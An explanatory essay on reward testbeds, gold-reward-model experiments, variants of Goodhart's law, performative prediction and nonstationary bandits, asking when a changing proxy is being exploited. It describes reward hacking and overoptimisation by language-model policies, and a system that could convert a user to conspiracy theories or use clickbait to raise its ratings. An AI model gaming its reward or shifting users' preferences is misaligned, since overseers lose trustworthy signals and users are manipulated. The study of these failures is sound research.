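# Changing reward proxies and adversarial Goodhart in reward testbeds

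## What does a reward testbed measure, and what is adversarial Goodhart?

In reinforcement learning, a computer system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the action, and shifts toward actions that scored well. Researchers call the system being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that maps situations to actions or, for a language model, prompts to responses. Designers seldom have a number for what they want, so they train the policy on a stand-in that a machine can compute but that is sometimes wrong. A reward testbed is an experiment that measures the effects of those errors. The experimenter trains a policy on the stand-in and keeps a second score, not used in training, for what the designer wanted.

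An app that books restaurant tables illustrates the difference between a true reward and a proxy reward. Its policy is the rule that turns a neighbourhood and an evening into a booking. The makers want users to enjoy the meal. That enjoyment is the true reward, but the makers cannot observe it, so they train the app on a proxy reward, the average star rating on a review site. The two usually agree, but a restaurant with a wonderful view and bad fish can have a high rating even though users won't enjoy the meal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls a reward misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks the options. One overrated restaurant is a small error of this kind, but a policy that searches a whole city for high ratings will find many.

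For language models, the usual proxy is a reward model trained on human judgements. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides the procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps. First, a language model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. Second, developers train the reward model on these labels. The reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that returns a single score, R, for each response. Training fits the scores to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Third, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until it writes responses that the reward model scores highly. By then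 the policy may be writing text very different from anything the labellers saw, and the reward model's scores for such text are extrapolations.

### The gold-reward-model method

An experimenter needs to know the true reward to observe how the proxy diverges from it. If the true reward is human preference, this means paying people for a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the humans with another reward model, and most later testbeds of this type derive from their design.

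They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold reward model, as the true reward. A language model wrote pairs of responses, the gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score was always labelled "preferred". The researchers produced 100,000 labelled pairs this way, set aside 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each proxy was therefore an imperfect copy of the gold model, which the researchers had access to.

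Next they optimised a policy against the proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They then plotted the proxy and gold scores against the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n. Picking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 6, and the best of 60,000 gives only about 10.

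The proxy score goes on climbing. The gold score climbs with it for a while, levels off and then falls, and training past that peak is what researchers call overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL distance, and with the starting policy's gold score set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

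α governs the early gain, and β governs how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that d, the policy scores no better on the true reward than it did before optimisation. The researchers fitted this formula to data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. β fell smoothly as proxies got larger. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but overoptimised by about the same amount.

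Such a testbed measures the loss that results when a policy optimises one function and the designer cares about another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out a second loss, which arises because human labellers sometimes prefer a response that only looks right. Real labels are therefore themselves a proxy for what people want. A gold model can't have this problem because its score is the true reward by definition.

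Researchers still work this way. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label new responses between rounds of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains policies on small proxies and reports how often a gold model prefers their outputs to reference answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses how far to optimize a policy given the number of comparisons used to train its proxy, a question the original formulas left open. The gold score can also rise and then fall when the proxy is a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

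The gold score does not always fall, though. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) averaged two gold models and measured the share of the proxy's gain that was not matched by a gain in the gold score, calculated as one minus the ratio of the gold gain to the proxy gain. By the end of reinforcement learning, this share was between 41% and 66%, yet the gold score had mostly flattened instead of dropping. They attribute the flattening to a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. Gao and colleagues had set this penalty to zero in most of their runs.

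### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general principle behind these curves is Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that the law covers at least four mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes them in more detail. Garrabrant writes V for the true goal and U for the proxy, and illustrates the variants with height and basketball.

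Regressional Goodhart arises because U is V plus some noise, so selecting for the highest U also selects for favourable noise, as when a team drafts players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes U to values so extreme that its usual relation to V no longer holds. For example, the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises U in a way that does not affect V, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller.

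Gao and colleagues interpret their own curves in these terms. If noise were the only problem, and both the noise and the true reward were normally distributed, the expected true reward would keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. The slope would be the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the variances of the true reward and the noise, which is never negative. Their gold score turns downward, so noise of this kind can't be the only cause, and they attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers so long that this is no longer true.

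Unlike the failures above, adversarial Goodhart requires someone who wants the proxy to fail. Garrabrant's definition supposes an agent A with a goal W that differs from V. The two goals depend on common resources, so they are opposed. If A knows that someone is optimising U as a proxy for V, A has an incentive to make high values of U coincide with high values of W. To the extent that A succeeds, selecting for high U produces high W, and U is no longer a good proxy for V. The post's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about being tall. For the booking app, it would be a restaurant owner who learns that the app selects restaurants by star rating and buys two hundred five-star reviews. The app then sends users to the restaurant, where the owner makes money and the users get a mediocre dinner.

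Manheim and Garrabrant define adversarial Goodhart by who causes the relation between metric and goal to collapse. In causal Goodhart, the cause is an action of the regulator, their term for whoever chooses the metric and acts on it, whereas in adversarial Goodhart "an agent with different goals than the regulator causes the collapse". This makes adversarial Goodhart a different kind of category from regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart, which describe how the metric and goal diverge. The agent may use any of those three mechanisms, for example by steering the regulator into extreme cases or by tampering with the causes of the metric. A testbed could therefore in principle produce the same curve with or without an adversary.

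Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the regulator supplies the motive. In the standard story, known as the cobra effect, British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders adopted the regulator's metric as a goal without sharing the regulator's purpose of having fewer snakes.

### The four parts of the definition

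Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from electricity markets that shows what the definition requires. Some power grids set prices with an optimisation program. The owner of a plant or a power line can time its maintenance so that the program sets prices that suit the owner, as the energy company Enron legally did. The owner is a second agent besides the market's operator, and it has a different goal, its own profit. It knows the proxy because the program's pricing criteria are public, and it can influence prices through its maintenance schedule.

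If any one of these conditions were missing, the case would not be adversarial Goodhart. A storm that brings down the same lines may move prices just as far, but it involves no second agent. An owner who shared the operator's goal would use the same knowledge of the pricing program to schedule repairs for harmless weeks. An owner who knew nothing of the program and carelessly closed the plant in August might do as much damage as Enron did. Manheim has a separate term, accidental steering, for failures in which several agents together change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate. A rival who understood the program perfectly but had no plant, no line and no way to bid could not use that knowledge.

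The defences that *Goodhart Taxonomy* considers fit this reading, since each targets one part. Keeping the proxy secret, as when a firm does not tell employees which metrics it uses, removes the adversary's knowledge. Choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it very hard is supposed to remove the adversary's means, by leaving it little control over which outcome is selected. Garrabrant doubts that secrecy would work against a superintelligent adversary, and he offers the second defence only because he has no better idea.

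The definition is less clear about how much the agent must know. Garrabrant's agent knows that someone is optimising U. Manheim's opponent has a model of its victim and selects the cases that the victim's model handles badly. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, say only that agents make the proxy worse "by intelligently manipulating it". A program trained to beat one particular opponent could plausibly satisfy Manheim's wording without knowing anything in the everyday sense. But in all three versions the agent's behaviour must depend on the proxy and serve the agent's own goal, so an error in the proxy is not enough by itself.

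The original gold-reward-model testbed contains no separate agent of this kind. The gold model is a fixed function, as is the proxy once its training ends, and neither gains anything when the two disagree. The policy does get a higher proxy score from the disagreement, but that score is the target its trainers gave it. Gao and colleagues count a policy that actively manipulates the proxy as adversarial, though they judged their models too weak for such strategies.

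In other testbeds, the reward source (the formula, reward model, human labeller or language model judge that produces the proxy reward) changes. Some experimenters let the source drift, meaning that it changes for reasons unrelated to the policy. Others refit it, meaning that they retrain or revise it on the policy's latest outputs to reduce its error. Because the proxy reward changes in both cases, it is easy to describe the source as the policy's opponent. Wolf and colleagues, for example, ask whether repeated retraining cures overoptimisation or only postpones an exploitation of the reward model "akin to persistent adversarial policies", although the labels in their experiment come from a gold model with no stake in the result. Conversely, what may be gaming can be described as drift. In *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, Akhbari (2026) writes of an evaluator's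 score drifting from true quality, but also describes the evaluator as the component most exposed to gaming.

A reward source that changes can be confused with one that someone is exploiting. Suppose reviewers on the restaurant site grow more generous over the years, which benefits some kinds of restaurant more than others, and the app's bookings get worse as a result. Users are worse off because the proxy changed, but no one changed it to profit, unlike in the case of the owner who bought two hundred reviews.

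## Does a changing proxy mean that someone is exploiting it?

A proxy can change without anyone exploiting it. Whether the proxy changes while the policy optimises it is a separate question from whether an agent with another goal acts to gain from the proxy's error, and all four combinations occur. For example, reviewers who grow more generous and an owner who buys reviews can make the same app's bookings worse by the same amount, but only the owner is acting to gain from the error.

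A proxy is fixed if the same outcome earns the same score for as long as the policy optimises against it. If the owner bought the two hundred reviews before the app began to learn, the proxy is fixed, because the inflated rating doesn't change after that. A restaurant that the site happens to overrate gains extra customers by luck, but it isn't exploiting the proxy unless it behaves as it does because of how the app chooses.

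| | No agent exploits the error | An agent with another goal exploits the error |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy stays fixed | A wind gauge reads too low in a gale | Loan applicants rearrange their payments to suit a bank's credit model |
| The proxy changes | A police force retrains a crime predictor on the crimes that its own patrols found | Websites tailor their pages to a search engine that keeps revising its rankings |

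The wind gauge example comes from Manheim and Garrabrant. The gauge reads low above the wind speed it was designed for, so the usual relation between measured wind and storm damage breaks down at the top of the scale. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats this cell in general form. It writes the goal G as M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the discrepancy, and studies the average of G among outcomes where M exceeds m, as m rises toward its maximum. Even with one optimiser and one unchanging function, the correlation between M and G can disappear, although in the benign case of the title G keeps rising as this happens.

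Manheim gives the example of a crime predictor that forecasts more crime in districts with large minority populations. The police send more patrols there, the patrols find more crime, and the next round of training treats those finds as confirmation. Each round changes the predictor and entrenches the original mistake, even if nobody involved wants the predictor to be wrong.

The credit model comes from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that alter what they predict. A bank trains a model on past borrowers' finances and defaults, then uses it to decide on loans. Applicants who learn which payment patterns the model favours can adopt them without becoming more likely to repay. This can work even if the bank's model never changes.

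In web search, changes to the proxy are a defence against spammers, who would do better if Google left its rankings alone. *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff and Wiegmann, 2024) studied low-quality commercial pages written to climb the rankings. According to Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse*, it found that Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the study and that ranking updates help for a time, but that search engines still seem to be losing to the spammers.

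Akhbari reads the variants of Goodhart's law as separating benign proxy drift from optimisation that exploits the gap between proxy and goal. This reading puts drift and exploitation at opposite ends of a single scale, which has no obvious place for the loan applicants, who exploit a fixed model, or the spammers, who exploit a changing one.

The same act can be causal or adversarial Goodhart, depending on the role of the person who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who alters pupils' test scores. If the teacher uses the scores to judge learning, the teacher has only ruined their own measure, which they class as causal Goodhart. If a school authority uses the scores and the teacher wants a bonus, altering them is adversarial Goodhart.

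John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) would probably put less weight on the columns. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, they argue that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, underlies Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the cobra effect, and operates in brains and ecosystems as well as in economies. Whenever incentives or selection rest on an imperfect proxy, they argue, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They may well be right about the pressure, but anyone repairing a proxy also needs to know whether the error will come back, which depends on whether someone has a reason to bring it back.

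### Three responses and a sponsor

Suppose that a policy can give response A, B or C, whose true rewards are 10, 8 and 2. The makers train a proxy on honest labels, but it mistakenly scores the responses 9, 11 and 2. The policy therefore picks B and loses two points of true reward. The makers look at what the policy is producing, collect fresh labels for B and refit the proxy, which lowers B's score to 8. A now has the highest score, so the policy picks it. The proxy changed in response to the policy, and the change raised the true reward from 8 to 10.

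Now suppose that a sponsor earns a fee whenever the policy picks C, and gets access to the refitted proxy for one afternoon. The sponsor raises C's score from 2 to 12. The makers then freeze the proxy and train the policy on it. The policy picks C, which loses eight points, and the proxy does not change at any point during training.

| Proxy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Policy picks | True reward |
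|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but mistaken | 9 | 11 | 2 | B | 8 |
| After honest refitting | 9 | 8 | 2 | A | 10 |
| Sponsor earns from C | 9 | 8 | 12 | C | 2 |
| Sponsor earns from B | 9 | 18 | 2 | B | 8 |

In the last row, the sponsor's fee depends on B, so the sponsor adds the 10 points to B instead. The honest mistake would have stayed where it was, because it didn't depend on anyone's fee.

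This matches the definition of agency in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which describes agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In the paper's worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and heads right, where the cheese is 90% of the time. If the experimenter changes this to 10% and the mouse has the chance to learn of it, the mouse heads left. A rock that happens to fit a pipe also affects the world, by cutting the flow of water, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider. The sponsor would adapt as the mouse does, while the honest mistake about B would stay the same, like the rock. An experimenter can therefore test a suspected adversary by changing what it earns from and checking whether its behaviour changes in response.

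The scores alone can't show whether someone is exploiting the proxy. In the first and last rows, the policy picks B and the true reward is 8. The proxy overrates B by 3 points in one case and by 10 in the other, but only because the sponsor added more points than B needed to win. A sponsor who added only 3 points to the refitted proxy's score for B would raise it to 11, which is enough to win, and would produce the same scores as the honest mistake.

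If that sponsor had arrived before the refit, it would have collected the fee without doing anything, because the policy was already picking B. A sponsor that was exploiting the proxy could be told apart from one that was just lucky only when the makers tried to correct the score. A sponsor whose fee depended on A would not harm the users.

A proxy can both change and be exploited if the makers keep refitting it while the sponsor of C keeps its access. Each refit returns C's score to 2 and the policy to A, and the sponsor then raises C's score back to 12. If the score spends equal time at 2 and at 12, the average true reward is 6, which is less than the 8 that the makers got with their original mistake. The sponsor might not need access to the scores if it could slip false labels into the data for the next refit, because the makers would then introduce the error themselves. Wolf and colleagues'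 repeated retraining includes the makers' refitting but not the sponsor's interference.

### When the world responds to a proxy

Makers often retrain a proxy because the world has reacted to it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a mathematical framework for such reactions. In the notation of Kehrenberg and colleagues, a model has parameters θ, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that the model meets after its makers deploy it. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that θ* itself brings about:

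θ* = argmin over θ of Risk(θ, D(θ*)).

If the loss and D are well behaved, repeated retraining converges to such a point. The resulting model is not always the best one, because another model might lead to data on which that model would do better.

D(θ) does not show why the data changed. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system that predicts the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers take that road that it jams, which makes the prediction wrong. The drivers have their own aims, but none of them gains from the wrong prediction. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. The districts want these pupils to graduate, even though each one who does so because of the help makes the prediction less accurate.

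The bank's credit model produces both kinds of reaction at once. Customers with a high predicted risk may have to pay more interest, which makes them more likely to default than the model predicted. These customers didn't cause the error and don't benefit from it. Other customers change their payment patterns to pass. If the bank knows only that its predictions have worsened since it deployed the model and that retraining helps for a while, it can't tell how much of the decline is due to gaming.

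Perdomo and colleagues state that performative prediction strictly includes strategic classification, the study of people who alter their features to get a favourable decision. Strategic gaming is therefore only one kind of response to a model.

Deliberate responses to a proxy can be strategic or adversarial. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) defines a strategic shift as one in which each input is changed to get the most desirable decision feasible, and an adversarial shift as one in which each input is changed to reduce accuracy as much as possible. Despite its name, adversarial Goodhart can involve either kind, and most of the standard examples are strategic. The sponsor of C wants the fee and doesn't care how accurate the proxy is. A saboteur would also add points to C, because C is the worst response, so the two would look identical at first. If the fee moved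 to B, the sponsor would add points to B instead, while the saboteur would keep adding them to C.

Self-interested changes to a proxy also need not hurt the designer. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, point out that the usual framework treats people as gaming the system because it assumes that changing their features never changes the true outcome, an assumption they drop. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a family discovers that a model of students' success counts the books in the home, and buys some. The family has gamed the model if the books stay on the shelf, but if the children read them, the proxy and the true outcome may rise together, even though the family's motive is the same.

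### Capturing a proxy that no one alters

The sponsor's proxy arguably did change, on the afternoon when the sponsor tampered with it. But Manheim and Garrabrant have a model in which no one ever tampers with the proxy. They name it after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures".

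A regulator has a goal G_R but can select only on a metric,

M_R = G_R + X,

where X is something irrelevant that gets into the measurement. An agent with a goal G_A sees which metric the regulator has chosen, and then makes an earlier selection using a metric of its own,

M_A = G_A · X.

In the booking example, G_R could be the quality of the food and X the view, since diners give extra stars for a view. The agent could be a landlord who takes a commission from some restaurants, and who lets seafront sites only to those restaurants and back-street sites only to the others. The landlord never writes a review, and the app keeps choosing restaurants by their stars.

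In a small version of this setup, G_R and G_A are each −1 or +1, X is −2 or +2, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The regulator keeps the states in which M_R is at least 1. Because X outweighs G_R, these are the four states with X = +2. G_A is +1 in two of them and −1 in the other two, so its mean is 0.

Now suppose the agent goes first and removes every state in which M_A is negative. This leaves the four states in which G_A and X have the same sign. The mean of G_A is still 0, so the agent has gained nothing yet. The regulator then applies the same rule as before and keeps the two states with X = +2, and G_A is +1 in both.

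| Who selects | States left | Mean G_A | Mean G_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Regulator only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent, then regulator | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's mean goes from 0 to 1, its maximum, while the formula for M_R stays the same. Manheim calls the agent's choice of metric "purely parasitic", because M_A is no guide to G_A until the regulator acts. The correlation between the two is zero over all eight states, but M_A is twice G_A among the states that the regulator keeps.

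The agent has taken control of the selection, but the last column shows that the regulator has lost nothing, because G_A and G_R are unrelated in this model. If the regulator raised the threshold to 3, both the agent and the regulator would get a mean of 1.

Harm requires conflicting goals. Suppose G_A always equals −G_R, which leaves four possible states. The regulator alone, with the original threshold of 1, still gets a mean G_R of 0. If the agent goes first, the only state that passes the regulator's test has G_R = −1 and X = +2, so the mean falls to −1. Raising the threshold to 3 no longer helps, because the agent has already removed the one state that could meet it, with G_R = +1 and X = +2. The definition in *Goodhart Taxonomy* includes this conflict. An experiment modelled on Campbell's law would have to add it, or the experiment could find capture without harm.

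Tampering with a proxy is hard to separate exactly from working around it. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, a blog draft of Manheim's classification, classifies the Campbell model as goal co-option, in which an agent modifies its victim's reward function or manipulates variables that the victim's model leaves out. In the published version, Manheim moves that model to adversarial optimisation and reserves goal co-option for opponents who control a system that the victim runs on or relies on. Under the published scheme, the sponsor who adds 10 to C co-opts the goal, the landlord practises adversarial optimisation, and the owner who buys reviews commits what Manheim calls input spoofing, though none of them needs the proxy to keep changing.

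### When the true reward moves

In all these cases the true reward is fixed, but in some systems the policy changes it by changing what people want. The booking app might send its users to so many loud tapas bars that they come to prefer them. The star ratings may then be a better guide to what users enjoy, even if the ratings have not changed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover such cases. It adds a variable θ for a person's current state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

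Their main example is Bob, whom a system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. In his natural state, Bob rates exposure at −100. A single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. Suppose the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. If it exposes him at every step, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. With a horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is therefore to expose Bob immediately and at every step after that.

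The proxy has no error here, since at every step the system received the rating that Bob would really give. Carroll and colleagues note that periodically retraining a reward model can fail in this case, because a person whose preferences have shifted may just express the new ones again. In the example with three responses, fresh labels corrected the score of B because the labellers still preferred A. If the policy's answers had taught them to prefer B, the new labels would have confirmed the score of 11, and it is not obvious that this would be a mistake.

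No planning horizon is safe, either. A system that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it does have an incentive to use clickbait, which gets the click now and loses the user's trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid clickbait but may have an incentive to convert Bob.

Influence has to be measured against a baseline. Carroll and colleagues compare how θ evolves under the policy with how it would have evolved under a policy that does nothing, and they count any difference between the two distributions as influence. The baseline is necessary because people's preferences also change for other reasons. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger and the wording of a question. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when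 they hear the equivalent death rate. A testbed that tracked preferences only under the trained policy would attribute all of these changes to the policy.

The definition doesn't separate good influence from bad, and Carroll and colleagues argue that no definition based on the mathematical structure alone could do so. They describe an AI personal trainer that nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired. She dislikes the nudges at the time but wants them once she is energised. This example has the same states, actions and rewards as Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories.

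They then compare eight objectives, which differ in which of a person's preferences count. One uses the person's initial preferences, another the final ones, and another whatever the person prefers at each moment. Each objective either encourages influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal policy. One of their own proposals accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person would like it at least as much as inaction. Under this rule, the system does nothing for both Bob and Diana. They doubt that a person has a single true reward function. Kanwal and Tran conclude, more radically, that alignment should mainly be about regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences.

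Whether anyone exploits the change is again a separate question. A chain of tapas bars might have paid for the bookings, or the app might have settled on tapas bars because they had good ratings. Carroll and colleagues expect commercial incentives to add to the problem, but Bob's system has no sponsor, and its influence on him follows from its objective alone. The usual testbed can't produce either case because its gold model is fixed. To study influence, an experimenter would have to let the true reward depend on what the policy does, and decide beforehand which version of Bob's preferences to use for scoring.

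## Why are changing and adversarial reward sources confused?

Much of the confusion comes from the word "adversarial". Machine learning researchers use it in several technical senses, most of which don't require an agent with a goal. An adversary can be a sequence of rewards that no one chose, or a component that the designers built to make a reward model more accurate. Readers who take the word in its everyday sense will think that most experiments with a changing reward source include an opponent.

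### Adversaries in online learning

Online learning is the study of algorithms that must act while still collecting data. Its standard problem is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each of T rounds, a player (the algorithm) picks one of K arms and sees only that arm's payout. The booking app faces a similar problem if it picks one of K restaurants every evening and gets feedback only on that dinner.

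In the simplest bandit problem, each arm's payouts come from a distribution that never changes. In the adversarial version, the payouts can follow any sequence, and a guarantee has to hold for the worst one. Researchers describe this as a game against an adversary who picks the payouts, which suggests an opponent. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) uses an equivalent definition in which only the player makes choices during the game. The adversary supplies a list of loss functions before the first round, and the function for round t assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to the player's whole sequence of actions up to that round. The paper calls adversaries strategic and possibly malicious, but its definition gives an adversary no payoff and doesn't require it to choose the worst losses.

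An adversary is oblivious if each loss depends only on the current action, and adaptive if it can also depend on earlier ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an oblivious case. An adversary with memory m can respond only to the last m actions. For m = 1, Arora, Dekel and Tewari give a friction cost for switching actions as an example.

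By these definitions, a reward source that drifts is an oblivious adversary. A policy-responsive source, meaning one that changes because the policy changed, is an adaptive adversary, whatever the reason for its response. The restaurant owner who bought two hundred reviews before the app began to learn is also an oblivious adversary, because the inflated rating doesn't depend on what the app has already booked.

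### Regret and policy regret

Regret measures how much worse a player did than some comparator, usually the best single action in hindsight. If X₁, …, X_T are the player's actions and f_t is the loss function for round t, then

regret = max over y of E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y) ].

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero. Against an adaptive adversary, though, the formula describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the player's real actions while the player secretly plays y. Arora, Dekel and Tewari therefore define policy regret, which lets the adversary react to the comparator's actions as well:

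policy regret = E[ Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) ] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

They prove that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adaptive adversary with unbounded memory. Their proof uses the fact that any algorithm picks some action y first with a probability p greater than zero. Suppose the loss is 0 in the first round, and in every later round it is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the algorithm's expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas playing any other action from the start would have given zero loss.

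Suppose the app tosses a coin to choose between two restaurants on the first of 1,001 evenings. Its expected loss and its policy regret are both 500. Its ordinary regret is zero because, from the second evening on, the loss is the same whichever restaurant it books.

The adversary in this proof permanently penalizes a player whose first action is wrong. It gains nothing from the player's loss, and it defeats every algorithm because it never forgets that action. If its memory is limited, the player can repeat each action for a batch of rounds longer than that limit and treat the batch's average loss as a single observation. For a bandit with a finite number of arms, this reduces policy regret to order T^(2/3).

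An opponent's motives affect what a player can achieve. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues begin with a case in which the two kinds of regret conflict. A player whose last two actions were the same earns 1/2 by repeating that action and 1 by switching, but a player whose last two actions differed earns 0. Playing one action forever earns about T/2, which is the most any strategy can earn. The ordinary regret of that strategy is also about T/2, because in every round a switch would have earned 1 instead of 1/2.

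They argue that such sequences are unlikely in practice, where opponents are more often self-interested than malicious. If both players in a two-player game use stable learning algorithms with sublinear ordinary regret, both also have sublinear policy regret, and the conflict disappears. An algorithm is stable, roughly, if a few different moves by the other side would change its behaviour only a little. A worst-case adversary is therefore a poor model of the sponsor who earns a fee when the policy picks C, and a defence built for the worst case may be stricter than necessary against that sponsor.

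### Drift and adversaries on one scale

Other bandit researchers limit how much the rewards can change. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, do so with a variation budget, V_T. If μ_t^k is the expected reward of arm k in round t, the budget requires that

Σ max over k of |μ_t^k − μ_{t+1}^k| ≤ V_T,

where the sum runs over rounds 1 to T − 1. The rewards can use up the budget gradually or in a few sudden jumps. The comparator here is the dynamic oracle, which picks the best arm in every round. The static oracle of the adversarial literature has to keep the same arm throughout.

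Besbes and colleagues show that the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can guarantee against the dynamic oracle is of order (K V_T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to a factor logarithmic in K. Their proof divides the rounds into batches of length Δ. In each batch, one arm chosen at random has an expected reward of 1/2 + ε, and the others have 1/2. If ε is about 1/√Δ, no algorithm can reliably find the good arm before the batch ends, so the player loses about εΔ = √Δ per batch, or T/√Δ in total. The rewards change by about ε between batches, which adds up to T/Δ^(3/2). Setting this equal to V_T gives Δ = (T/V_T)^(2/3) and a total loss of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3), for a fixed number of arms. The researchers call this construction a worst-case "strategy" of nature, but its random draws don't depend on the player's actions.

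*Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2022) places drifting and adversarial bandits on one scale. Its comparator divides the rounds into at most S_T stretches and keeps to one arm within each. It is the static oracle when S_T = 1 and the dynamic oracle when S_T = T. In the paper's example with three arms and three rounds, each arm gives a reward of 1 in a different round and 0 otherwise. The comparator's total reward is 1 if it can't switch arms, 2 if it can switch once and 3 if it can switch twice.

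For a fixed number of arms and ignoring logarithms, the best achievable regret is of order (S_T T)^(1/2) while S_T is below V_T^(2/3) T^(1/3), and of order V_T^(1/3) T^(2/3) above that. With a million rounds (T) and a variation budget (V_T) of 1, and ignoring constants as well, the best achievable regret against the static oracle is about 1,000. It rises to about 10,000 when the comparator has 100 stretches (S_T = 100), and adding more stretches doesn't increase it further.

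The adversarial bandit allows much larger changes in rewards than the drifting one, with V_T of order T. Its regret is still only of order T^(1/2) because it is measured against the static oracle, which is much easier to match than the dynamic oracle. No algorithm achieves sublinear regret against the dynamic oracle when V_T can be of order T.

On this scale, "adversarial" is the label for the end at which rewards can change the most. It is then easy to suppose that a reward source becomes more adversarial as it changes more. But V_T adds up the sizes of the changes and takes no account of who made them or who gained. This is clear from the earlier example with three responses, whose true rewards are 10 for A, 8 for B and 2 for C. After an honest refit, the proxy scored them 9, 8 and 2. (The theorems assume rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling would affect only the units.)

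| Change to the proxy | Variation | Policy then picks | Regret on the new proxy | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest refit lowers B from 11 to 8 | 3 | A | 0 | 0 |
| Sponsor of B raises it from 8 to 11 | 3 | B | 0 | 2 |
| Sponsor of C raises it from 2 to 12 | 10 | C | 0 | 8 |
| Generous labellers add 10 to every score | 10 | A | 0 | 0 |

The honest refit and the sponsor of B use the same amount of variation. So do the sponsor of C and the labellers whose generosity harms no one. The landlord who rented seafront sites only to favoured restaurants would use none, because the proxy's formula stayed the same.

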